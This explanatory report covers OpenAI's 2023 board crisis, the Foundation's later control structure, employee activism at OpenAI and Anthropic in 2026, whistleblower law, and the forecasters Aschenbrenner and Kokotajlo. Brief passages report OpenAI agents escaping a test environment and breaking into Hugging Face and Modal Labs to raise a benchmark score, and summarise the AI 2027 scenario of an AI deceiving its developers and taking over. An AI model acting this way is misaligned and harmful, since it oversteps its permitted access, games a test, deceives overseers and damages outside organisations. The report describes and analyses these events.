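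Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever did not check her account with several of the people it named. He said the episode taught him how important first-hand knowledge is. Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was sometimes deceptive (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among*, 2026). Altman blamed "misunderstandings" and denied trying to deceive the board (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026).

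WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that a loss of trust had led to the dismissal, rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation, reinstates him* reported that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

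The review deserves some caution. Taylor and Summers chose the law firm, WilmerHale, and oversaw its work (OpenAI, 2023), and both had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders cannot check how the firm weighed the evidence. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, when the review ended.

### How employees and Microsoft gained leverage

The directors could remove Altman, but they could not make anyone work for his successor, force investors to buy shares, or easily replace the compute that Microsoft supplied.

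Many employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, had offered to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The offer was due to close in early December, and nobody had been paid yet. While Altman was still out, Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" unless he returned.

Microsoft's job offer gave OpenAI employees an alternative to staying. The company had begun preparing by Saturday, although the offer looked improvised. It had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary and estimated that hiring OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion, according to Slashdot's *The Microsoft-OpenAI Files*. That was about $32 million per employee.

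A simple model shows how the share sale and the job offer worked together. Let *S* be the value to an employee of staying at OpenAI under the board's choice of leader, if all their colleagues stay too. Suppose that this value falls in proportion to the share of colleagues who leave, *n*. If the best outside job is worth *M*, the employee should leave when

*M* > *S*(1 − *n*), or equivalently *n* > 1 − *M*/*S*.

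The table uses invented values.

| Situation | *S* | *M* | Share of colleagues who must leave before the employee does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share sale goes ahead, ordinary outside jobs | 10 | 3 | 70% |
| Share sale collapses, ordinary outside jobs | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Share sale collapses, Microsoft hires everyone | 6 | 5 | 17% |

Losing the share sale gave employees less reason to stay, and Microsoft's offer reduced what they would lose by leaving, so a mass resignation became much more believable. The letter made it more believable still by showing each employee how many others might leave.

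Most employees probably did not want to work for Microsoft. If Altman's return would restore the full value of 10, they would prefer that to a Microsoft job worth 5. They could bring him back by threatening to leave, as long as the board believed the threat.

Microsoft also had good reason to prefer Altman's return. Nadella testified that the company had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI" (GeekWire). According to Courthouse News, he worried that employees would leave in large numbers, and he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a rival or joining Google or Musk's xAI. Reinstating Altman would achieve this without costing Microsoft $25 billion.

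The directors' alternatives were getting worse. The Anthropic merger had failed, and two other technology executives had reportedly turned down the CEO job. One was Alexandr Wang, whom Meta later put in charge of its AI teams. Shear threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence against Altman (*The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*).

Toner's remark about destroying the company makes some sense as a bargaining position, since a board willing to accept that outcome is harder to threaten with it. But Sutskever testified that he definitely did not think at the time that destroying the company would serve the mission, which helps explain why he changed sides. He said he was not worried about losing his shares, though in 2026 he estimated his stake at about $7 billion (ABC7 News).

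Even after Sutskever changed his mind, the other three directors still had a majority of the four-person board and could have refused to leave. They used that power to bargain, and Altman's side agreed to let D'Angelo keep his seat, to accept the investigation, and to leave Altman and Brockman off the new board. Altman's side might not have made these concessions if it had not needed the directors' consent.

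Microsoft also had a say in who joined the new board. When Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud, was suggested, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, replied "strong, strong no" in messages with Altman and Nadella (GeekWire). Nadella also objected to her because of her ties to a competitor. One person he suggested, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, later became a director. Nadella testified, correctly, that OpenAI could have ignored his advice, but few boards would lightly ignore a partner they depended on so heavily.

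Microsoft then became a non-voting observer on the board, but gave up that role in July 2024 (Meyer, 2024, *It’s for the best that Microsoft and Apple won’t be observing OpenAI’s*). It probably lost little leverage by doing so, since it had exerted so much pressure in 2023 without an observer's seat.

### Why the board lost

People have offered several explanations for the board's defeat, and each predicts something different.

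| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Weak formal authority | Someone could overrule the directors or block the dismissal in court |
| Poor preparation | Predictable reactions would surprise the directors |
| Failure to explain | People who knew the evidence would support the board |
| Staff loyalty to Altman | Employees would back him even when it cost them money |

Weak formal authority is the least convincing explanation for why the dismissal failed. Nobody overruled the directors, and Altman could return only after they agreed. WilmerHale found that they had acted within their discretion in firing him.

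There is much more evidence of poor preparation. OpenAI had three chief executives in five days, counting Altman, and the first person the board chose to replace him soon wanted him back. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about the dismissal. He said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". The law firm WilmerHale concluded that the directors had not foreseen how much the dismissal would destabilise the company, and criticised them for not letting Altman respond to their concerns (Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board as law firm’s review rips*).

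But better preparation would have been risky. To secure Microsoft's support or find a committed successor, the directors would have had to tell more people, any of whom could have warned Altman. He might then have persuaded one of the four to change their vote. A safer option would have been to wait until the share sale closed in December, when employees would have had less to lose.

The board also hurt itself by not explaining its decision. Nadella said he could not get a clear reason from the directors, and Shear had to threaten to resign to get evidence. A fuller explanation might have won over some employees, but knowing the evidence did not keep Murati or Sutskever on the board's side. She had supplied much of it and he had written the memo, yet both signed the letter.

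Some of the loyalty to Altman was genuine. Brockman and the three researchers resigned on Friday, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. The 745 signatures are weaker evidence of loyalty, because most people signed when Altman's return was also in their financial interest. Signing also meant giving up much less than resigning, and refusing could have been awkward when nearly everyone else had signed. Toner has said many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman.

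Comparing employees who had many shares to sell with those who had none would help distinguish loyalty from financial motives, but nobody has published such a comparison. Sutskever and Murati both signed the letter, then left OpenAI in 2024 and started their own companies, so signing did not always reflect lasting loyalty.

The dismissal most likely failed because the board acted when employees and Microsoft both had strong reasons to resist, and it had done too little to change those reasons. Sutskever's scientific reputation did not help the board much. Most of OpenAI's staff sided with Altman, a chief executive with no degree, against Sutskever, the company's most eminent researcher, who then joined them. Employees have since tried to use similar leverage over company policy, but they are rarely as united on those issues.

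### What the non-profit controls now

OpenAI restructured in October 2025 after negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission as well as consider its investors. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, while employees and other investors held the rest.

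The Foundation controls the company through a special class of stock, Class N, rather than through its 26% stake. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), this stock gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. Any change to the company's mission and any sale of the business also require the Foundation's approval. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, notes that the Foundation would keep control of the board even if it sold all its ordinary shares. Those shares and its rights to more were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

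The Foundation can also remove the company's directors, but accounts differ on whether anyone else can. Delaware's attorney general said the Foundation alone had this power, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Not For Private Gain, a group that opposed the restructuring, says the power is not exclusive. The California agreement uses the word "sole" for appointing directors but not for removing them.

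The Foundation has a separate safety committee that can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but attends the company's board meetings only as an observer. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not investors' profits.

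Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model's release, without meeting resistance, and that its requests for information had caused other delays (Not For Private Gain (2026)). The public does not know which models were delayed or for how long.

Kolter's committee can act only on what it knows. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff, and could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier warning signs.

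In September 2026, the Foundation appointed the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano to its board and the safety committee. Like Kolter, he is a non-voting observer on the company's board (OpenAI Foundation). But *OpenAI Report Card*, published by critics of the company, notes that the Foundation's other nine directors, including Altman, sit on both boards. The Foundation therefore relies mostly on the company's own directors to oversee the company.

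The overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's would make another dismissal harder. A majority of the Foundation's 11 directors is six, so Kolter and Christiano would need four allies who also sit on the company's board. Employees and investors would also have more to lose, since the restructuring valued the company at about $500 billion, almost six times its valuation in the 2023 share sale. But OpenAI now has about 4,500 employees, and no rival could easily offer to hire them all.

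Delaying a model is less likely to provoke a revolt than dismissing a chief executive, because employees keep their jobs, their leader and their shares. A long delay could still be costly just before OpenAI sells shares to the public, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner. Bracy and Not For Private Gain call for OpenAI to explain how the Foundation's control would work after such a sale. Even if the sale left every legal right intact, the safety committee might find those rights harder to use once a delay could cut OpenAI's market value by billions in a day.

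## Staff pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI's employees had a financial reason to want Altman back in 2023. In 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic objected to their companies' lobbying, an executive's political donation, and the speed of AI development, and the changes they wanted would not make them richer. Some of those changes happened. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) quotes employees who said they had helped, but executives were also reacting to a serious security incident and growing public hostility to AI.

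### Why researchers have leverage

A lab can buy more chips with investors' money, but it still needs people who know how to train a model on them. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, mentions an expert's guess that about 100 people in the world could make a state-of-the-art model. The number had already grown by then, but pay suggests such people are still scarce. The essay put standout researchers' pay at $5 million or more a year, and Curi reports that competition later in 2025 pushed the largest packages into the hundreds of millions. Rival labs readily hire one another's staff, so a researcher can leave a lab without giving up the work.

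Researchers can affect a decision without resigning if their employer thinks they might. Suppose that refusing a demand raises employee *i*'s chance of leaving by *pᵢ*, and that losing this person would cost the company *cᵢ*. If agreeing to the demand would cost *K*, the company does better to agree when

*p*₁*c*₁ + *p*₂*c*₂ + … > *K*.

The table uses invented numbers.

| | Cost of losing one person | Rise in chance of leaving | People needed for an expected loss of $10 million |
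|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce senior researcher | $100 million | 10% | 1 |
| Junior safety researcher | $1 million | 50% | 20 |
| Contractor | $20,000 | 50% | 1,000 |

A company may therefore worry more about one mildly annoyed senior researcher than about a dozen junior ones who are ready to quit. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

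Even the best researchers can't simply overrule their employers. Executives control the budgets, and according to the Brookings essay, no single employee could probably stop the release of a model. Some people have resigned because they could not change their company's direction, but others, often with similar ideas, took their places.

### The super PAC and the Illinois bill

In 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates who favour the AI industry. Super PACs are American political groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reports that Leading the Future expected another $25 million from the couple in the first quarter of 2026.

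OpenAI also lobbied under its own name, supporting an Illinois bill in April 2026 to limit AI companies' liability for catastrophic harm. Its representative warned legislators about a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements", according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*.

Employees complained about both the super PAC and the bill. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* cites an employee's account of a tense meeting in May, where staff pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to clarify OpenAI's relationship with the super PAC. On 1 June, OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) announced that no outside political group spoke for the company. Ten days later, Brockman told staff on Slack that he had no plans to donate more "at this time". He said he felt terrible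 that the group had "become so much of a distraction for people here".

Brockman's message is the best evidence that staff pressure changed something in 2026. He was writing privately to colleagues and said he was concerned about the effect on them. He wrote it more than a month before OpenAI disclosed its security incident, so the disclosure cannot explain it. But the money was already late by the end of March, before the May meeting, and Brockman said in an interview that month that he disagreed with some of the group's spending, so he may have had doubts even without staff pressure.

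Leading the Future could manage without the second donation, which would have added about a third to the nearly $76 million it had raised by the end of June (Inc., 2026). The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, had raised about $742,000, and in July some OpenAI employees said they would give it more than $200,000 between them. Inc. suggested that their job titles might matter more than their money. If so, working at OpenAI serves as a political credential because it suggests that a donor has seen the risks firsthand.

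The 1 June statement pleased several employees, but it did not mention that Lehane had advised on setting up Leading the Future, as Transformer reported. It also omitted a claim by the head of an affiliated group that OpenAI was one of its funders, which OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied. Staff had enough leverage to get a public statement, but they still depended on the company for the facts.

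OpenAI also dropped its support for the Illinois liability bill within weeks of the complaints and endorsed SB 315, a much stronger safety bill. The timing again fits staff pressure, but the liability bill was also controversial outside the company, and the new position suited OpenAI's interests. Lehane wanted states to pass similar laws that Congress could later copy, which would avoid the patchwork of state laws OpenAI had complained about. Employees may have sped up a change that executives could see advantages in.

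OpenAI's new position may have influenced its allies. After the company endorsed SB 315, an affiliate of the super PAC Leading the Future did too. The super PAC then endorsed New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, after spending millions of dollars against the politician who sponsored it.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. During the attack, the agents also broke into at least one other company, Modal Labs. Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

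A week later, employees of frontier labs published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, as MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reported. They wanted governments and companies to be able to slow down if necessary, but did not demand an immediate slowdown.

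Nolan (2026) noted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the letter had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day, some from senior executives. Willison (2026) gave a total of 1,324 on 2 August. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs his own AI company, Safe Superintelligence. Their support made the letter harder to dismiss, but it also makes the letter a poor example of staff forcing their bosses to act. The signatories also did not threaten to resign, unlike the OpenAI staff who signed the 2023 letter.

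OpenAI responded warmly to the letter. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company said the world might at some point need to pace AI progress, and that it hoped to help develop the means to do so. Altman said much the same on a podcast within days of the break-in. The letter may have made this easier to say, but Altman had already paused training because of the break-in.

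Other executives went further that autumn. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. In November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, whose title echoes the employees' letter. He proposed that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The measure they suggested came from Pachocki, according to The Next Web.

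These proposals resemble what the employees wanted, but executives had their own reasons to make them. A lab that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, so an executive worried about safety may want a rule that binds everyone. The employees probably influenced executives more by showing that staff would support such a rule than by giving them the idea. By early December, the proposals had not led to a law requiring any lab to slow down.

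The signatories also had a practical reason to act soon. In September, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that AI agents could already do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. If agents take over more of the research, labs will depend less on each researcher, and employees will have less power to object.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

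In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years as a researcher, saying AI labs were "gambling with our lives". About 100 million people saw his posts on social media, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). He gave up his equity when he left, about two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*.

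Giving up the equity is a signal in Spence's sense, because it would be a strange choice for someone who privately thought Anthropic was safe. It is good evidence that Coxon meant what he said, but not that he was right, since a sincere person can misjudge a danger.

Outsiders can learn more about that from his colleagues' reaction. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Curi says that several other employees also endorsed Coxon's concerns. Hubinger's job involves the problem Coxon described, and he still worked for the company he was criticising, so readers who had never heard of either man could reasonably give his agreement some weight.

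Coxon's resignation attracted attention, but its effect on Anthropic's decisions is uncertain. Amodei called for a slowdown that same month, but the July break-in and the employees' letter had already made the idea more respectable, so the timing alone doesn't show how much the resignation contributed.

### OpenAI and the California bills

OpenAI's position on AI regulation in California changed over about a year. In August 2025, it recommended to Governor Gavin Newsom that the state avoid duplicating other governments' rules, including Europe's (OpenAI, 2025). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also opposed SB 53, but asked the state to strengthen the law in August 2026. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI endorsed four more California bills.

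The change began before the break-in. On 15 July, six days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) praised safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. The table lists OpenAI's policy changes and Brockman's decision alongside their possible causes.

| Change in 2026 | Earlier staff pressure | Other possible causes | Stated reason |
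|---|---|---|---|
| Spring: OpenAI switches to a stronger Illinois bill | Complaints about the liability bill | Outside criticism and a wish for similar state laws | The new bill could help set a national standard |
| June: Brockman stops donating | Complaints about the super PAC | His own doubts about its spending | It had become a distraction for staff |
| August: OpenAI asks for a stronger SB 53 | "Pacing the Frontier" | The July break-in | To raise safety standards across the industry |
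| September: OpenAI backs four California bills | "Pacing the Frontier" | The break-in and pressure from legislators | A "recent jump in capabilities" |

The Hugging Face break-in best explains OpenAI's request in August. OpenAI wanted companies to be required to notify any organisation whose systems their models broke into during development or testing. This closely matched what had happened to Hugging Face, and KQED reported that the existing law did not cover the incident. Employees may have supported the change, but OpenAI would probably have needed to propose something like it even if employees had stayed silent.

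Commercial motives are also possible. Fortune (2026) noted that stricter rules could hinder OpenAI's competitors and that asking for them could reassure regulators and investors.

On September 4, state legislators Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois added to the pressure by calling on AI companies to agree to a safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI endorsed the four California bills. Lehane wrote that the company had previously declined to endorse some of them but reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities.

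That endorsement came after the legislature had passed all four bills, and on the same day that Newsom signed two of them, which covered independent safety assessments and AI auditors, according to ThePrint. Even if employees persuaded OpenAI to support those two, that probably did not affect whether the bills became law.

Both sides have reasons to tell the story in their own favour. Employees like to think their efforts worked, while managers who admit giving in to pressure can expect more of it. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that internal debate was good, but that what the company saw in its own technology "ultimately drives" its policy. People close to the companies told her that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. Staff pressure probably mattered most in the spring, because after July executives had strong reasons to change course anyway.

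The changes of position led some policymakers in Washington to see the companies as inconsistent. One person close to the Trump administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company was no longer leading on policy. A White House official disagreed and called OpenAI an incredible partner.

### Three dismissals in October

At the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*), which it called a "significant breach of trust" (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits*). It denied firing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out, but did not say what information was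 involved.

The researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak said the company had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

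Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job includes talking to an outside investigator can still reveal information that company policy protects, and a company can enforce such a policy more strictly against people it finds troublesome. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the policy to judge, and OpenAI may have good reasons to keep both private.

The researchers warned that the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to speak freely. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't easily tell what they may say to an outside evaluator, so the safest choice is to say less. METR and similar groups would then learn less about OpenAI's models.

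When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, it gave the public about as little explanation as its board had given for firing Altman in 2023. But the dismissals did not threaten other employees' shares, as Altman's removal had, so the researchers' colleagues had much less financial reason to revolt.

### Google and Project Maven

The best-known earlier staff campaign took place in 2018 at Google, which was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, a program that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

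The link between staff pressure and the decision is much clearer here than in most of the 2026 cases. The employees objected to one contract, and within two months of their letter becoming public, Google announced that the contract would end. Google had little other reason to abandon the work, since the Pentagon wanted it to continue. The employees changed Google's policy for about seven years, until the company removed its promise about weapons and surveillance in February 2025, but Project Maven continued with other companies.

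In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk". OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take Anthropic's place. Nearly a thousand OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their employers to keep similar limits, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. By organising across companies, they were trying to stop rivals from taking on military work that another company had refused, as had happened with Maven. "Pacing the Frontier" used the same approach for much the same reason.

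### Who can afford to object

Senior researchers with rare skills risk the least by speaking out, because rivals want to hire them and many are already rich. Curi reports that top researchers often receive their shares on favourable terms and have considerable freedom to criticise the industry on social media.

A junior safety researcher has fewer options. Only a handful of companies give safety researchers access to unreleased frontier models, and a manager at one may know managers at the others. Someone who leaves early may also lose shares that would have made them financially secure. Employees on an H-1B work visa generally have up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor or leave the United States. A warning from such a person may deserve attention because it was so risky to give, but the company can ignore it with little consequence.

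Contractors have the weakest position. In 2025, more than 200 people who rated and edited answers from Google's AI products lost their jobs during a dispute over pay and working conditions. They worked through an outside firm, GlobalLogic, and Google said it was not their employer. Contractors may see many examples of a model misbehaving, but they rarely know enough about its design to explain why, and their employer can replace them quickly.

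California's SB 53 protects some of these people. The Legislature's analysis lists "enhanced whistleblower protections" among the law's main provisions. Since January 2026, SB 53 has barred frontier developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. It also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models and notices a danger may not qualify. Earlier drafts also covered contractors and unpaid advisers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments reduced the number of people eligible and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

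The law also protects employees only when they report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company who can investigate or fix the problem. It does not mention journalists, social media or independent evaluators. It therefore would not have covered Coxon's posts if he had stayed at Anthropic, and it most likely would not have covered Korbak's communications with METR.

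An older California law protects a much wider group of employees, including those who report suspected legal violations to the government. But an AI company can do something dangerous without breaking any law, and both statutes generally exclude freelance contractors. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill that would protect AI whistleblowers, including independent contractors.

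Someone who wins a retaliation case may recover lost pay or their old job, but the case can take years, and the company may have released several newer models by then. A well-known researcher who posts a warning can start at a rival the next month, but a freelance contractor who notices the same problem has no such offer, and SB 53 would not stop the company from ending the contract.

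## Former OpenAI staff as forecasters: Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo both left OpenAI in April 2024 and are now much better known for forecasting AI than for their work there. Two months later, Aschenbrenner published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*, and started a hedge fund. Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, and was the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes far more capable than people within three years. Neither has a doctorate or held a senior post at OpenAI.

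### How they left OpenAI

Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany, entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated at 19 as valedictorian, with majors in mathematics, statistics and economics. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the economist Tyler Cowen had called him one of the top young economists Cowen had met, and had advised him to skip graduate school. He then joined the FTX Future Fund, where a team of four gave away money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried until Bankman-Fried's fraud came to light in November 2022. In 2023 he moved to OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people.

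OpenAI said it fired Aschenbrenner for leaking internal information, according to Goldman (2025) in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into…* Aschenbrenner says the "leak" was a planning document on safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, and that this was normal practice at the time.

Aschenbrenner gives a fuller account of his firing in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. He had written a memo warning that foreign spies could steal OpenAI's models, and sent it to some board members after a security incident. OpenAI gave him a formal warning. When it fired him months later, he says, it told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again. An OpenAI spokesperson said his security concerns "did not lead to his separation".

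Aschenbrenner and OpenAI agree that he sent a document outside the company, but disagree about whether it was sensitive and whether the memo influenced the decision to fire him. He was also one of the few employees who had not signed the letter demanding Sam Altman's return, and Woo and Palazzolo described him as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, so managers may have had other reasons to distrust him. But OpenAI fired a second researcher over alleged leaks at the same time, which would also fit a general crackdown.

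Kokotajlo left a doctorate in philosophy to study the future of AI and joined OpenAI's governance team in 2022. He resigned because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, even though his shares were worth about $1.7 million, which he said was at least 85% of his family's wealth.

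Vox reported these terms in May 2024. Within days Altman apologised, and OpenAI released most former employees from the promise and said it would not take back anyone's vested shares. Kokotajlo therefore probably lost nothing, but he could not have known that when he refused. He shares the credit for the change with Vox's reporter and the people who gave her documents. OpenAI could have dismissed the story more easily if no former employee had been willing to be named.

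### The argument of *Situational Awareness*

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". By AGI he means models that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, according to Axios' summary for a general audience, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024).

He bases the date on trends in compute and in the efficiency of algorithms. Each had been improving by about half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of 10^0.5, or roughly 3.2. Together they give

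10^0.5 × 10^0.5 = 10 times a year,

or 10,000 times in four years. Aschenbrenner thought the gain between GPT-4 and the end of 2027 could be larger still, and expected further improvement from turning chatbots into agents. By his estimate, a similar leap had taken models from the level of a preschooler (GPT-2) to that of a smart high-school student (GPT-4). Another such leap would bring them to the level of an AI researcher. Large numbers of automated researchers could then make a decade's progress in a year or less, much as I. J. Good had suggested in 1965.

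The second half of the essay is about politics. Aschenbrenner argues that the labs' security is too weak to stop China from stealing their models, and that the US government will end up running AGI development in 2027 or 2028 through something like the Manhattan Project.

The growth in compute can be measured, but Aschenbrenner's comparison of models with schoolchildren is much less precise, since a model can outscore students in exams and still be unable to do a job. His political forecast doesn't follow from any trend line. In December 2026, a year before his date for AGI, the leading labs were still competing companies.

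### The scenario in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents take over coding early in 2027, then research, and become superintelligent by the end of the year. China steals one of its models. OpenBrain's researchers then find signs that their newest system is deceiving them. In one ending, the company keeps racing and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, it slows down and builds a safer system, which leaves a small group with enormous power.

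Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the first few months, then asked what would most plausibly happen next, and continued in that way. The probability of the whole story is therefore

P(story) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × …

If a scenario has five steps and each has a 60% chance of following from the last, the whole scenario has only about an 8% chance of happening. Adding detail makes a scenario easier to imagine but less likely to come true in full. Kokotajlo accepts this in an interview with Collier (2026) for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He thinks writing scenarios is still useful because a writer who has to fill in every step notices when the steps don't fit together.

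The title also suggests more confidence about the date than the forecasters had. At publication, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median estimate was somewhat later. In November 2025, they added a note explaining this.

### Who read them and what changed

*AI 2027* soon reached the White House. In May 2025, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). Later that month, Vice President JD Vance told Douthat that he had read Kokotajlo's paper and was worried about the subject. But when Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

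Vance did not name a decision that the scenario had changed. His answer shows that a reader can take the race with China, which both publications describe, as a reason to keep going. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI at the same time as Aschenbrenner, raised a similar concern when he told Goldman that people in Washington who wanted to speed up AI would use *Situational Awareness* even if Aschenbrenner disagreed with them.

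*Situational Awareness* circulated among technology founders, investors and national security officials, and Ivanka Trump praised it on social media. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. The proposal closely resembled what Aschenbrenner had described five months earlier. But the commission had no power to start such a programme, and it might have made the same recommendation without him, because many people in Washington already saw AI as a race with China.

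Kokotajlo also testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. Senators can call a witness for many reasons, including to support a position they already hold. By early December, Congress had not passed a law regulating frontier AI.

### Aschenbrenner's hedge fund

Aschenbrenner clearly changed what investors did. His fund, also called Situational Awareness, buys shares in companies that should benefit from AI, such as makers of memory chips and owners of data centres. It managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025 and $45 billion at its peak in 2026, according to *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026).

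Some investors gave the essay part of the credit. Graham Duncan, who personally invested in the fund and advises it, told Goldman that he found the essay "provocative". He was also impressed that the fund bought shares in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap, capable model and other investors sold. One large technology fund reportedly decided not to sell after an analyst said, "Leopold says it's fine."

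The fund's effect on AI itself is less clear. When it buys existing shares in a chip company, the money goes to the previous owner. The company benefits only indirectly, because a higher share price makes it cheaper to raise money later. The fund also bought a large private stake in Anthropic, which may have given the company money more directly, but Anthropic had plenty of other investors. A former strategist in the effective altruism movement still thought a fund of this size was "meaningfully providing capital" to the race Aschenbrenner had warned about.

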